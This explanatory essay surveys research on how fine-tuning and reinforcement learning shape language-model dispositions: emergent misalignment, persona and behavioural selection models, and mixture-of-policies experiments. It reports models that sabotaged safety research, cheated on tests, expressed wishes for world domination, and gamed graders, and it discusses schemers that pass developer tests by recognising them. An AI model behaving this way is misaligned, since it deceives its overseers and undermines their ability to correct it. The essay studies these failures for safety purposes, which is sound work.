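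The fine-tuning data contained only code, but the models sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned, roughly, if it acts against the interests of the people it is supposed to serve. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions models that expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world.

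A control experiment used the same insecure code but had the users in the training data explicitly ask for it. The model did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't explain the effect. It matters that the assistant gave flawed code to someone who wanted working code. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the article by Marks and colleagues, similarly reports that a Claude model that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but not when the training prompts asked it to cheat.

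Later work produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that models trained on these datasets gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% for earlier datasets, and that models with only 0.5 billion parameters show the effect.

The usual measure is the percentage of answers that a second language model, the judge, rates as both coherent and misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave such answers only 4.5% of the time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or the threshold substantially changes the rate for the same answers, and that the rate doesn't distinguish misalignment from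 a general loss of ability. Percentages from different experiments are therefore hard to compare.

Fine-tuning can also damage safety training without any harmful data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, built two datasets from the same chemistry questions on a public forum, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Both made the model more misaligned on other subjects, but the downvoted answers had a larger effect. The quality of the answers can explain only the difference between the two effects. For this reason, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* pairs each harmful dataset with a matching harmless one.

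### The narrow rule costs more

A model could fit the insecure code by learning only to write flawed code, but training tends to make it misaligned more broadly. In the 2026 paper *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why by comparing the efficiency and stability of the narrow and general solutions. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the general solution is much easier to reach.

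The linear model from the corridor example shows how a general solution can need smaller weights than a narrow one. Suppose one feature, of size 2, is present in everything the assistant writes, and another, of size 1, is present only in answers to medical questions. The training data contains only harmful medical answers, so the input is $(2, 1)$ and the target is 1. Gradient descent from zero again gives the weights $(0.4, 0.2)$. On a question about cooking, the input is $(2, 0)$ and the output is 0.8, so most of the harmfulness carries over.

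Fitting the data would take a weight of 0.5 on the general feature alone, or 1 on the medical feature alone. The narrow rule therefore requires a larger change, and it fits no training example better than the general rule does. If the general feature had size 0.5 instead of 2, only a fifth of the harmfulness would carry over to cooking.

These sizes are invented, but the general feature could plausibly be large in a real model, because recognising a writer who means harm helps to predict text on any subject during pretraining, whereas recognising one who means harm only when discussing medicine is rarely useful.

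Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the training steps over time, would lead to a narrower solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several schedules. Some repeatedly made the steps large again, which might move the weights from one solution to another. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss also behaved better on other subjects. The differences they found were small, and the largest shrank as they added test questions, as one would expect if it came from noise.

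In most of the other experiments, too, models with lower training loss were more misaligned on other inputs. Stopping training early may therefore reduce this misalignment, but the model will also have learned less from the data. The search for narrower solutions covered only one model and one dataset, so it doesn't rule out a training schedule that could produce them.

### Old names for birds

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also generalise widely. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. The model took on the character of someone from the 19th century, an effect they called "weird generalization". Marks and colleagues mention that the model would say the United States has 38 states.

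The effect was much weaker in models with public weights. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) strengthened it by adding ordinary data. They put the name Michael before each request that received an obsolete bird name. For example, Michael asked for a kind of bird and the assistant answered "Swallow-tailed Hawk". In the added examples, James or Alice made the request and the assistant answered with a name from the same book that is still in use, such as "Sharp-shinned Hawk".

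They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b, and asked them ten general questions unrelated to birds. A judge model decided whether each answer sounded like the 19th century. After training on only 600 obsolete bird names, Qwen gave such answers to 8.1% of questions that mentioned Michael. When the training data also included 20,000 examples with modern bird names, Qwen's rate rose to 71.9% and Gemma's reached 77.3%. The rate stayed low when questions mentioned other names instead of Michael.

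The number of obsolete names also mattered. With the same total amount of data and training, Gemma reached only 7.7% when 100 of the examples had obsolete names. With 5,000 examples in total, both models scored at most 4.9% when the names were all modern or all obsolete, and did best with a mixture.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights. A version with two features is easy to solve by hand. The feature "the user asks for a bird" has size 3, "the user is Michael" has size 1, and the output is how old-fashioned the answer should be. Ten examples with obsolete names have the input $(3, 1)$ and the target 1. Each example with a modern name has the input $(3, 0)$ and the target 0. The penalty has strength 1.

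| Examples with modern names | Weight on "asks for a bird" | Weight on "is Michael" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.83 |

A general question from Michael activates only the second feature, so the output equals that feature's weight. Without the modern names, the bird request accounts for most of the old-fashioned style, and a general question does not contain that request. With the modern names, a bird request is not enough to produce the style, so the second feature has to account for it.

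The same 600 examples can therefore have almost no effect on other subjects or a large one, depending on the rest of the dataset. A developer can't predict what a suspicious batch of data will do by fine-tuning on that batch alone. GPT-4.1 and the smaller models also differed, perhaps because pretraining gave their features different relative strengths, so a forecast for one model may not hold for another.

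### What sort of character would write this?

The regression can explain how far a behaviour spreads only after someone guesses which features the data will strengthen. Marks and colleagues propose the persona selection model as a way to make that guess. A model learns in pretraining to predict what many different people and fictional characters, called personas, would write. A chatbot is such a model continuing a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and later training mainly refines which character the Assistant is.

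Training the Assistant to give an output $y$ in response to an input $x$ should make it more like the sort of character who would say $y$ in response to $x$, so one can predict the effect of training by asking what that character is like. For example, someone who slips security flaws into a client's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, and someone who uses obsolete bird names is more likely to be living in the 19th century.

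In the strictest version, fine-tuning works like updating probabilities on evidence. For two candidate characters $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid A)}{P(\text{data} \mid B)}$$

Suppose the pretrained model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is honest rather than malicious, and a malicious character is ten times as likely as an honest one to write each insecure program. If the examples count as independent evidence, the odds are even after three programs and 1,000 to 1 in favour of malice after six. But if the user asks for insecure code, an honest character is about as likely to write it as a malicious one, so the odds hardly change.

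A third candidate is a character who writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful. This character fits the data as well as the malicious one does, so the odds between the two stay as they were after pretraining, however many insecure programs the model is trained on. The data underdetermine the outcome here as they did in the corridor, and the inductive bias is the pretrained model's expectations about people.

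In an experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", with no examples of Pangolin speaking. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. This result is hard to explain if fine-tuning only strengthens behaviour that the data demonstrates. On the persona account, a description of a character is evidence about that character, just as a sample of its speech is.

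Researchers found a feature inside GPT-4o that became more active after fine-tuning had made the model misaligned. Misaligned behaviour increased when they strengthened the feature and decreased when they suppressed it. In pretraining text, the feature activates on quotations from morally questionable characters.

It is hard to say what would count against the persona account. Marks and colleagues compare a chatbot's strange mistakes to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know the right temperature. Only a third explanation, that the author chose the number for some other purpose such as sending readers a coded message, would contradict the account. They attribute errors like "9.11 is greater than 9.9" to the model's limited ability. That is reasonable, but it lets the account fit almost any odd behaviour.

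Text outside the Assistant's turns provides a better test. In one experiment, the user's message described a coin flip that would decide between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. In one example where heads meant the preferred task, the model assigned 88% probability to "heads" and 1% to "tails". The pretrained version typically assigned about 50% to each.

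Text prediction alone gives no reason to favour one side of a coin, so later training must have changed more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes. They don't think the result shows which explanation is right.

Understanding the Assistant's character may also not be enough if the model can switch characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a knowledgeable character who lies. Or it could simulate an honest, knowledgeable character most of the time and switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character would be lying, but the system as a whole would still mislead the user.

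The account depends on the model having gained most of its abilities in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can produce a strong chess player from random weights, with no human characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues think longer training of that kind might make chatbots less like personas. In their experience, though, the account did not become a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly increased training after pretraining.

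### One character or many dispositions

In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (November 2026), Betley argued for a vocabulary that corresponds more closely to how training changes a model. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the model that influences its actions and that particular contexts can activate. He quotes the example of a robot that grabs trash whenever its trash detector responds to something near the centre of its view. Such a pattern is a disposition, and a model may have a great many of them.

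If fine-tuning changes one character, the model's behaviour should change wherever that character speaks, whereas if fine-tuning changes several separate dispositions, the behaviour should change mainly on inputs that activate those dispositions.

To measure how misalignment spreads, Li and colleagues selected 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, choosing ones a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations on each prompt and calculated their distance from the average activation on the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on insecure code or one of three kinds of bad advice, and a judge scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 100.

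Prompts nearer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. The formula for a rank-1 addition roughly predicts this if $v$ points towards the typical training activation, because the push $v \cdot x$ is then largest for inputs similar to the training data.

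The correlation overstates how well one can predict the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from the best-performing layer of the network. Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes to a prompt. Adding a random token or so to the end could change the harmfulness score by tens of points. Li and colleagues predicted such changes better using a direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but this direction is available only after fine-tuning.

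For comparison, Li and colleagues instructed the original models to be evil. Averaged over four models, the correlation with distance was −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply install a general evil persona. In the Olmo model, however, the two correlations were almost the same, at −0.66 and −0.65.

Their other evidence is harder to reconcile with a single persona. Rewriting bad advice as code greatly reduced its effect, even though the content was the same. They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from each fine-tuned model, based on average differences in its activations. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). When they removed the medical-advice direction from the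 Olmo model trained on medical advice, its misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction from the same model instead raised them to 15.3%.

The persona account could still be right if the two datasets select different characters, such as a reckless adviser and a saboteur, or if the Assistant becomes a different character when Michael is asking. But then much of the prediction depends on the context. For practical forecasts, thinking about characters suggests what the new behaviour might be, and distance from the training data suggests where it is most likely to appear.

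### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared it with reinforcement learning by testing models on versions of their training tasks with changed rules or visual appearance. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the changed versions, while supervised fine-tuning appeared to make models memorise the training rules. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the gap widened with more training, because supervised fine-tuning kept improving results on the original task while worsening them on the changed versions. Reinforcement learning still needed some supervised fine-tuning first, to make the model produce answers in a consistent format.

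One likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives sometimes, while imitation can push it towards answers it would almost never give. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) cites measurements in which models stayed closer to their starting point under reinforcement learning and forgot less. As in the corridor, staying close preserves old behaviour on inputs the new training doesn't cover, which helps only if that behaviour was good.

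These comparisons may also have given the two methods different amounts of data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of task, such as science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. During that training the model wrote eight solutions to each problem, while the usual imitation dataset contains one. Hou and colleagues therefore enlarged the imitation data in stages.

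| Solutions in the imitation data | Approximate number | Score on other tasks, compared with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per problem | 15,000 | Lower |
| As many correct solutions as in reinforcement learning | 39,000 | Slightly lower |
| As many solutions as in reinforcement learning, including wrong ones | 138,000 | Similar or better |

They think the wrong solutions may have helped because many contain correct intermediate steps. They used another language model to label the solutions and found 138 methods, most of them rare. The larger datasets also included more of the rare methods. As the data grew, the trained models used these methods more often on other tasks and solved more questions with them.

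The source of the solutions also mattered. With one solution per problem, the model generalised better from solutions by its own reinforcement-trained version than from a larger model's, and better still from a 70:30 mixture of the two. With the full 138,000 solutions, a 90:10 mixture beat reinforcement learning.

This shows that imitation can pass on much of the ability gained through reinforcement learning. It doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary, because nine tenths of the best dataset came from a model already trained with it. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* likewise found that ordinary imitation can match or beat reinforcement learning with suitable data. A developer predicting how well an ability will transfer should therefore look at how many solutions the data contains, how varied they are and how close they are to what the model would write itself.

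Averages can also hide what went wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the model that imitated one solution per problem from the larger model scored 1.1, compared with 9.2 before fine-tuning. Most of the questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10. A score that far below chance suggests the model often failed to give its answer in the expected form.

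These tests measure whether an ability carries over from one subject to another, but provide little evidence about which goals or traits carry over with it. The Claude model that cheated on coding tasks learned to do so through reinforcement learning, and its misbehaviour generalised widely too.

### Making a forecast before fine-tuning

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a chatbot on 3,000 replies from its customer-service staff, all denying that the product is at fault. The company first needs to work out what each reply would be evidence of, given the message it answers. The replies suggest a well-informed employee if the complaints were unfounded, but someone who lies for an employer if many of the complaints described a known defect. Marks and colleagues similarly argue that training a chatbot to claim that it doesn't know its confidential instructions should make it more willing to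 lie in general, while training it to say that it can't reveal them should not.

The developer then lists several people who might have written the replies, such as a loyal employee, a liar and someone reading from a script, and notes what each would do on an unrelated subject. The pretrained model can help rank them. The developer puts a short description of one author before the replies, records the probability that the model assigns to the replies, and repeats this for the other authors. This gives a rough estimate of $P(\text{data} \mid A)$ for each author $A$. The estimate leaves out how plausible each author was to begin with, and it can't distinguish between authors who would have written the same replies.

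To find the wider rule that fits most easily, the developer looks for contrasts in the data. "Deny faults in our product" is narrower than "deny faults", but only examples in which the assistant admits some other fault would favour the narrower rule. If there are none, the developer should expect the denials to spread to other faults. The developer should also check separately for any name, format or system prompt that appears in all of the suspicious examples and none of the ordinary ones, because the behaviour may become attached to it, as the 19th-century style became attached to Michael.

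Next, the developer can take a large pool of realistic prompts, rank them by how close their activations in the original model are to those of the training prompts, and predict the largest changes for the closest ones. The developer can also fine-tune a second model on honest replies to the same complaints, to measure how much of any change comes from fine-tuning itself.

All of this should be written down before training starts, because it is easy to think of a character that fits the result once the result is known. Experts surveyed before emergent misalignment was published did not expect the effect, even though the persona account now explains it easily.

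## Working out which dispositions reward selects

The customer-service forecast used each training reply as evidence about the sort of character who would write it. In reinforcement learning, the developer instead supplies a grader (whatever process assigns the reward) that scores the model's own answers. Forecasting therefore requires working out which of the model's existing dispositions lead to high scores.

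In 2025 Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model for working out which dispositions reward selects. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) call it the clearest discussion they know of how AI systems generalise at the level of behaviour. They present their own experiments, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, as a special case of the model.

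In this model, a disposition's influence is how much it affects the system's actions. One could estimate it by disabling the relevant part of the network and measuring how much the action probabilities change. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produced a rewarded action, so a disposition gains influence when the behaviour it causes earns reward.

Forecasting which dispositions a model will end up with requires a prior as well as the reward. The prior covers everything else that makes some dispositions more likely than others, such as pretraining and the network's bias towards simple functions. Mallen and Shlegeris compare combining the two to Bayesian updating. They recommend spreading the forecast over all the dispositions that remain plausible, instead of picking the one that would earn the most reward, because nobody trains a model until its reward is as high as it could be.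 Many current models probably finish training without learning some kinds of cheating that would have earned them more reward, because they never tried them.

### Three kinds of motive with the same score

In this vocabulary, a motive for X is a disposition that favours actions the system expects to lead to X. Like "goal" in goal misgeneralisation, the term describes only behaviour, so even "close every bracket you open" counts as a motive.

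Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that predicts what people like. A forecaster draws a causal diagram in which the agent's actions affect the test results and the score, which together determine the reward. The reward determines which dispositions still have influence when people use the agent, and that influence affects the world further. To judge a motive, the forecaster finds its target on the diagram and asks whether an agent that pursued this target well would also raise its own reward.

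Whether training strengthens a motive sometimes depends on what the agent can do. For example, a log file might record every reward without affecting training. Training will reinforce an agent that wants a high number in the log if its best option is to write good code, since that raises both the reward and the logged number. If the agent can edit the log directly, it may do that instead, and training will not strengthen the motive.

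Mallen and Shlegeris find three kinds of motive that would do as well as possible in the coding example.

| Motive | Its target | Likely behaviour once in use |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking, which includes reward-seeking | Reward, or continued influence for its own sake | Probably still does whatever it expects training to reinforce |
| Scheming | Something that continued influence would help bring about, such as power years later | Seeks power when it sees a good opportunity |
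| A patchwork of narrower motives | Things that lead to reward in particular kinds of task, such as passing the visible tests | Depends on the pieces, and may resemble behaviour in training |

All three would cheat to pass a faulty test if cheating were rewarded, so seeing a policy cheat doesn't tell us which motive it learned, just as seeing a policy run down the corridor didn't tell us whether it was seeking the coin or the exit.

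The motive the developer intended may not be among the three. An agent that wants to follow instructions will refuse to write wrong code to satisfy a wrong test, so it loses reward that the other agents collect. This makes the intended motive less likely but does not rule it out, because its prior may be high. Pretraining text contains many helpful people, and developers often train models on descriptions of the behaviour they want.

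A patchwork of narrow motives is fast and reliable on familiar tasks but gives no guidance on new kinds of task. On those tasks, a general motive such as reward-seeking can still lead to the high-scoring action, so training strengthens it. If a developer uses only a handful of reward functions, though, one narrow motive for each may be enough. Scheming takes longer because it requires an extra step of reasoning, from a distant goal to the need for reward now. One argument for expecting scheming is that a great many distant goals would lead to it, but this is a counting argument, so it is open to Belrose and Pope's objection.

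Developers also select among models after training. For example, they might test an agent by credibly offering it high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, even if it expected the developers to retrain it afterwards. An agent that wants lasting influence would decline, as would a schemer that recognises the test. If developers discard the models that accept, they remove reward-seekers and may keep schemers. Mallen and Shlegeris think earlier discussions neglected this sort of selection.

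### What the behavioural selection model leaves out

The main objection is that the model leaves out reflection. A capable system may think about its own motives, notice that they conflict and settle on something that reward never favoured. In later clarifications, Mallen and Shlegeris accepted this and said reflection might turn out to be the main cause of AI motives. They also expect something like culture to matter once systems have better memories and pass notes to one another. They compare this with people, who get much of their motivation from culture rather than from selection in the ancestral environment.

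Motives that produce the same behaviour in training are worth telling apart because they may lead to different behaviour in more capable models. Seeing a model cheat on tests doesn't show that it seeks reward. If it cheats out of a narrow habit learned on coding tasks, a more capable version would probably not pursue reward in unprecedented ways, whereas a more capable reward-seeker has a reason to.

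The order of events in training can also affect which dispositions reward selects. A model that loses reward early on for a clumsy form of cheating may never try a subtler form that would have worked, in which case a diagram of one typical episode will predict the wrong outcome. If training continues while people use the system, the forecast also needs a date, because the model's dispositions may change.

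### A mixture of fixed policies

Barzdukas and colleagues turn the central idea into equations by treating a model as a mixture of $N$ policies:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response. The model in effect picks policy $i$ with probability $w_i$ and responds as that policy would. Training leaves the policies fixed and adjusts only the logits $\eta_i$, which can be any numbers and determine the weights $w_i$.

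If policy $i$ earns an average reward of $r_i$ on the training tasks, the mixture earns $\bar{R} = \sum_i w_i r_i$. Raising one logit increases that policy's weight and shrinks all the others in proportion. Gradient ascent on $\bar{R}$ therefore changes each logit at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

If three policies have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.8. The first logit rises at a rate of $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ and the second at $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$, while the third falls at $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. The third policy therefore loses weight, and the first grows relative to the second even though they earn the same reward, because it started with more weight.

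Barzdukas and colleagues prove that both effects are general. Every policy that earns less than the best one eventually loses all its weight. When two policies tie for the best reward, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller keeps growing. This growth comes from the factor $w_i$. The model follows the more common policy more often, so that policy receives more of the credit.

One can follow the example further, because $e^{-\eta_2} - e^{-\eta_1}$ and the sum of the three logits both stay constant during training.

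| Weight of the losing policy | Weight of the first winner | Weight of the second winner | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.999 |

The reward rises by less than 0.01 between the last two rows, which would be hard to see on a training curve, but the second winner's weight falls by more than half. If the two winners act differently on some unfamiliar input, the model's behaviour on that input is still changing substantially.

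The widening gap between equal winners depends on the assumption that training adjusts logits in this way. Under the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, each weight, rather than its logit, changes at the rate $w_i(r_i - \bar{R})$, so two equal winners keep the same ratio. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a noisy equation of roughly this form for reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a mechanical check such as a unit test provides the reward. In that equation, the growth of each answer also depends on how far the updates for other answers carry over to it. If updates carry over most between answers that share a strategy, a strategy that starts with more probability should grow faster, and the gap between equal winners would still widen.

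### Alice and Bob

To test the idea on a real network, Barzdukas and colleagues built a mixture. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each multiple-choice science question and wrote responses for two characters. Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, and Bob does the reverse. Each response begins with the character's name.

They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on 1,500 of these responses, four for each of 375 questions. Afterwards the model responded as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, whatever the label. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all with label A, and rewarded it only for correct answers, whichever name it used.

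When trained on label A, the model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions with label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while its accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 0.40 to 0. When it was trained on label B instead, it became Bob, and its accuracy on label A fell sharply. The figures are averages over five random seeds.

Before any of this training, the model scored 0.65, so reinforcement learning appears to have taught it very little about science. The training changed which character responded, and Alice's refusals on label B came with that change. Accuracy on A rose less than one might expect from the doubling of Alice's share. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to their testing method, which always took the most likely next token and so exaggerated small imbalances between the characters. In preliminary runs with random sampling, accuracy doubled from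 0.30 to 0.60.

A larger version had six labels and twenty policies, one for each way of choosing three labels to answer on. Training used labels A, D and F. One policy answered on all three, nine on two of them, nine on one, and one on none, so most of the policies earned some reward. The policy for A, D and F still replaced all the others, and accuracy on B, C and E went to 0.

Another version used years as labels. Three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused anything later, and they made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the initial data. Training on 2025 questions should reward the last two policies equally. After this training, the 2025 policy produced 81% of responses, so its lead over the 2026 policy had grown from three to one to at least four to one. One would expect this if the initially more common of two equally rewarded policies increases its lead, although the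 difference is modest. After further training on 2026 questions, the 2026 policy produced 96% of responses. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at 0, so a developer who kept retraining on the latest year would always have had a model that failed on the next year's questions.

Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments are very artificial. They put the competing policies into the model themselves, marked each task with an explicit label and made each policy announce its name. They then relaxed these features one at a time. The result was the same in models of up to 27 billion parameters and when two different question sets replaced the labels. It was nearly the same when the policies reasoned in English or Chinese instead of announcing names. They found it difficult to relax several features together.

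The experiments therefore show that selection can produce this failure, but not how often it does. The assumption that the policies stay fixed is also doubtful for long training runs, because they teach new skills. Heavy reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning hard for people to read, which is difficult to explain as selection among human-like characters from the pretraining text.

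### Why varied training may favour general dispositions

When training tasks vary, a disposition that works on all of them has an advantage over one that works on a single kind. *Physics of RL*, an essay from early 2026, uses a mathematical toy model to work out when this advantage is enough for reward-seeking to beat behaviour that earns high reward without considering reward.

In the model summarised by Puria (2026) in *Puria's Shortform*, a system has several motives it may act on in each domain, meaning a family of tasks. Each motive leads to behaviour whose expected reward depends partly on skill. Highly rewarded behaviour becomes more skilled. It also strengthens the motive behind it and weakens the other motives in that domain. Skills and motives then carry over to other domains, and do so more when the domains are similar.

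The mixture equations give a simplified version of the argument. Suppose there are $N$ domains. In each, the model uses a domain-specific trick in 50% of its attempts, reasons about reward in 1%, and fails in the other 49%. The trick and the reasoning both always earn a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.51, so in each domain the trick's logit rises at a rate of $0.5 \times 0.49 = 0.245$ and the reasoning's at $0.01 \times 0.49 = 0.0049$.

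But suppose the reasoning is one disposition that all the domains share, so that its gains add up. With 10 domains, its logit rises at a rate of 0.049, a fifth as fast as each trick's. With 100 domains, it rises at 0.49, twice as fast as each trick's. The two rates are equal at 50 domains, which is the ratio of the starting shares, and with more domains than that the shared disposition eventually takes over in every domain. If it started at 0.1% instead of 1%, it would need more than 500 domains. The threshold is inversely proportional to the starting share, so plotting one against the other on logarithmic scales gives a straight line. *Physics of RL* likewise found that more diverse training can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, with a roughly straight boundary on such a plot.

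The effect remains even if total training is held fixed, because with 100 domains each trick gets only a hundredth of the training, while the shared disposition gets all of it.

The result depends heavily on how well updates carry over from one domain to another. If an update that strengthens reasoning about reward in one domain strengthens it only a tenth as much in each of the others, the two dispositions are evenly matched at 491 domains instead of 50. The tricks may also carry over between similar domains. A thousand coding tasks with the same kind of unit test probably count as one domain here, because the same trick works on all of them.

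The simplified version also assumes that both dispositions already earn full reward. A model that is bad at predicting what its grader will reward would earn less at first. It might still catch up, because thinking about reward could help it find good strategies sooner than trial and error would. The argument also isn't specific to reward-seeking. A general disposition to do what the user asked would benefit from variety in the same way if it earned as much reward.

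### How much the starting model matters

Reward can act only on behaviour that occurs. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration, meaning what the model happens to try during training, determines which motives reward can act on. If a disposition appears in one attempt in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in 1,000 attempts, in which case training has no opportunity to strengthen it.

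When two dispositions earn equal reward, the mixture equations predict that whichever started out more common eventually takes over. A developer could therefore try to make the intended disposition common before reinforcement learning begins. How much this helps when a rival earns slightly more depends on the equation. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of the odds between two policies changes at a constant rate equal to the difference in their rewards. If the rival starts at odds of 1,000 to 1 against and earns 0.1 more, it becomes equally common after $\ln(1000)/0.1$, or about 69, units of time. Starting at a million to one against only doubles this, to about 138.

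With gradient ascent on the logits, a policy that starts out rare is also learned slowly. Raising the odds against it from 1,000 to 1 to a million to one multiplies the time needed by about 1,000. A good starting model would cause only a short delay at the lower odds, but at the higher odds the delay could outlast any realistic training run. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, the agents' first goal still affected their choices after a second stage of training, which is at least evidence that the effects of a starting point can persist.

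Real training has features of both equations, so neither figure is a forecast. Puria urges humility about predicting the effects of interventions that target motives, especially if the system might resist them. Before training, the developer can still record how often the model acts on each disposition in each domain, including rare dispositions. During training, the developer can check whether the rare dispositions appear in the sampled attempts.

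### Measuring the pressure on a trait

A trait can spread without earning anything itself. Under the replicator equation, the share of responses that have some trait changes at a rate equal to the covariance between having the trait and earning reward:

$$\frac{d\bar{z}}{dt} = \sum_i w_i\, z_i\,(r_i - \bar{R}) = \operatorname{Cov}(z, r)$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if policy $i$ has the trait and 0 if not, and $\bar{z}$ is the trait's share. For the trait "says its name is Alice", suppose Alice earns 0.6 on label A and Bob earns 0. With equal weights the average reward is 0.3, so Alice's share grows at $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. The grader ignored the name, but the name occurred together with correct answers.

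This is the simplest possible case, with fixed policies and one domain. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 3 December 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common. It is meant to give people common ground for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, like the ones above about patchworks and schemers. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework empirically on more than one training pipeline and model.

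A framework of this kind could help most with unwanted traits that nobody rewarded on purpose. For example, a model may become more deceptive during training. If the deception itself earned reward, the developer has to fix the grader. If it only accompanied other behaviour that earned reward, it may be enough to add examples of that behaviour without the deception.

Covariance alone can't distinguish these cases. That requires changing the suspected cause, which for reward-seeking is a belief, and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

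### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that pursues its grader's approval and a model that does what its developers intend will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines reward-seeking by how a model would act if the grader rewarded something else. A model seeks reward to the extent that it represents its grader and that its beliefs about what the grader rewards affect its behaviour. The paper treats this as a matter of degree, and a model may seek reward on coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

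The obvious test for reward-seeking is to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it. In one example, the user asked for an odd number while accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training chose an even number. But a model may recognise that it is being tested. In another example, the model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, and such reasoning makes a reward-seeker look loyal to users.

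Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and training manuals, that describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens. The documents describe what each authority wants but never show an AI system acting on those preferences, so the model can't learn the behaviour by imitation.

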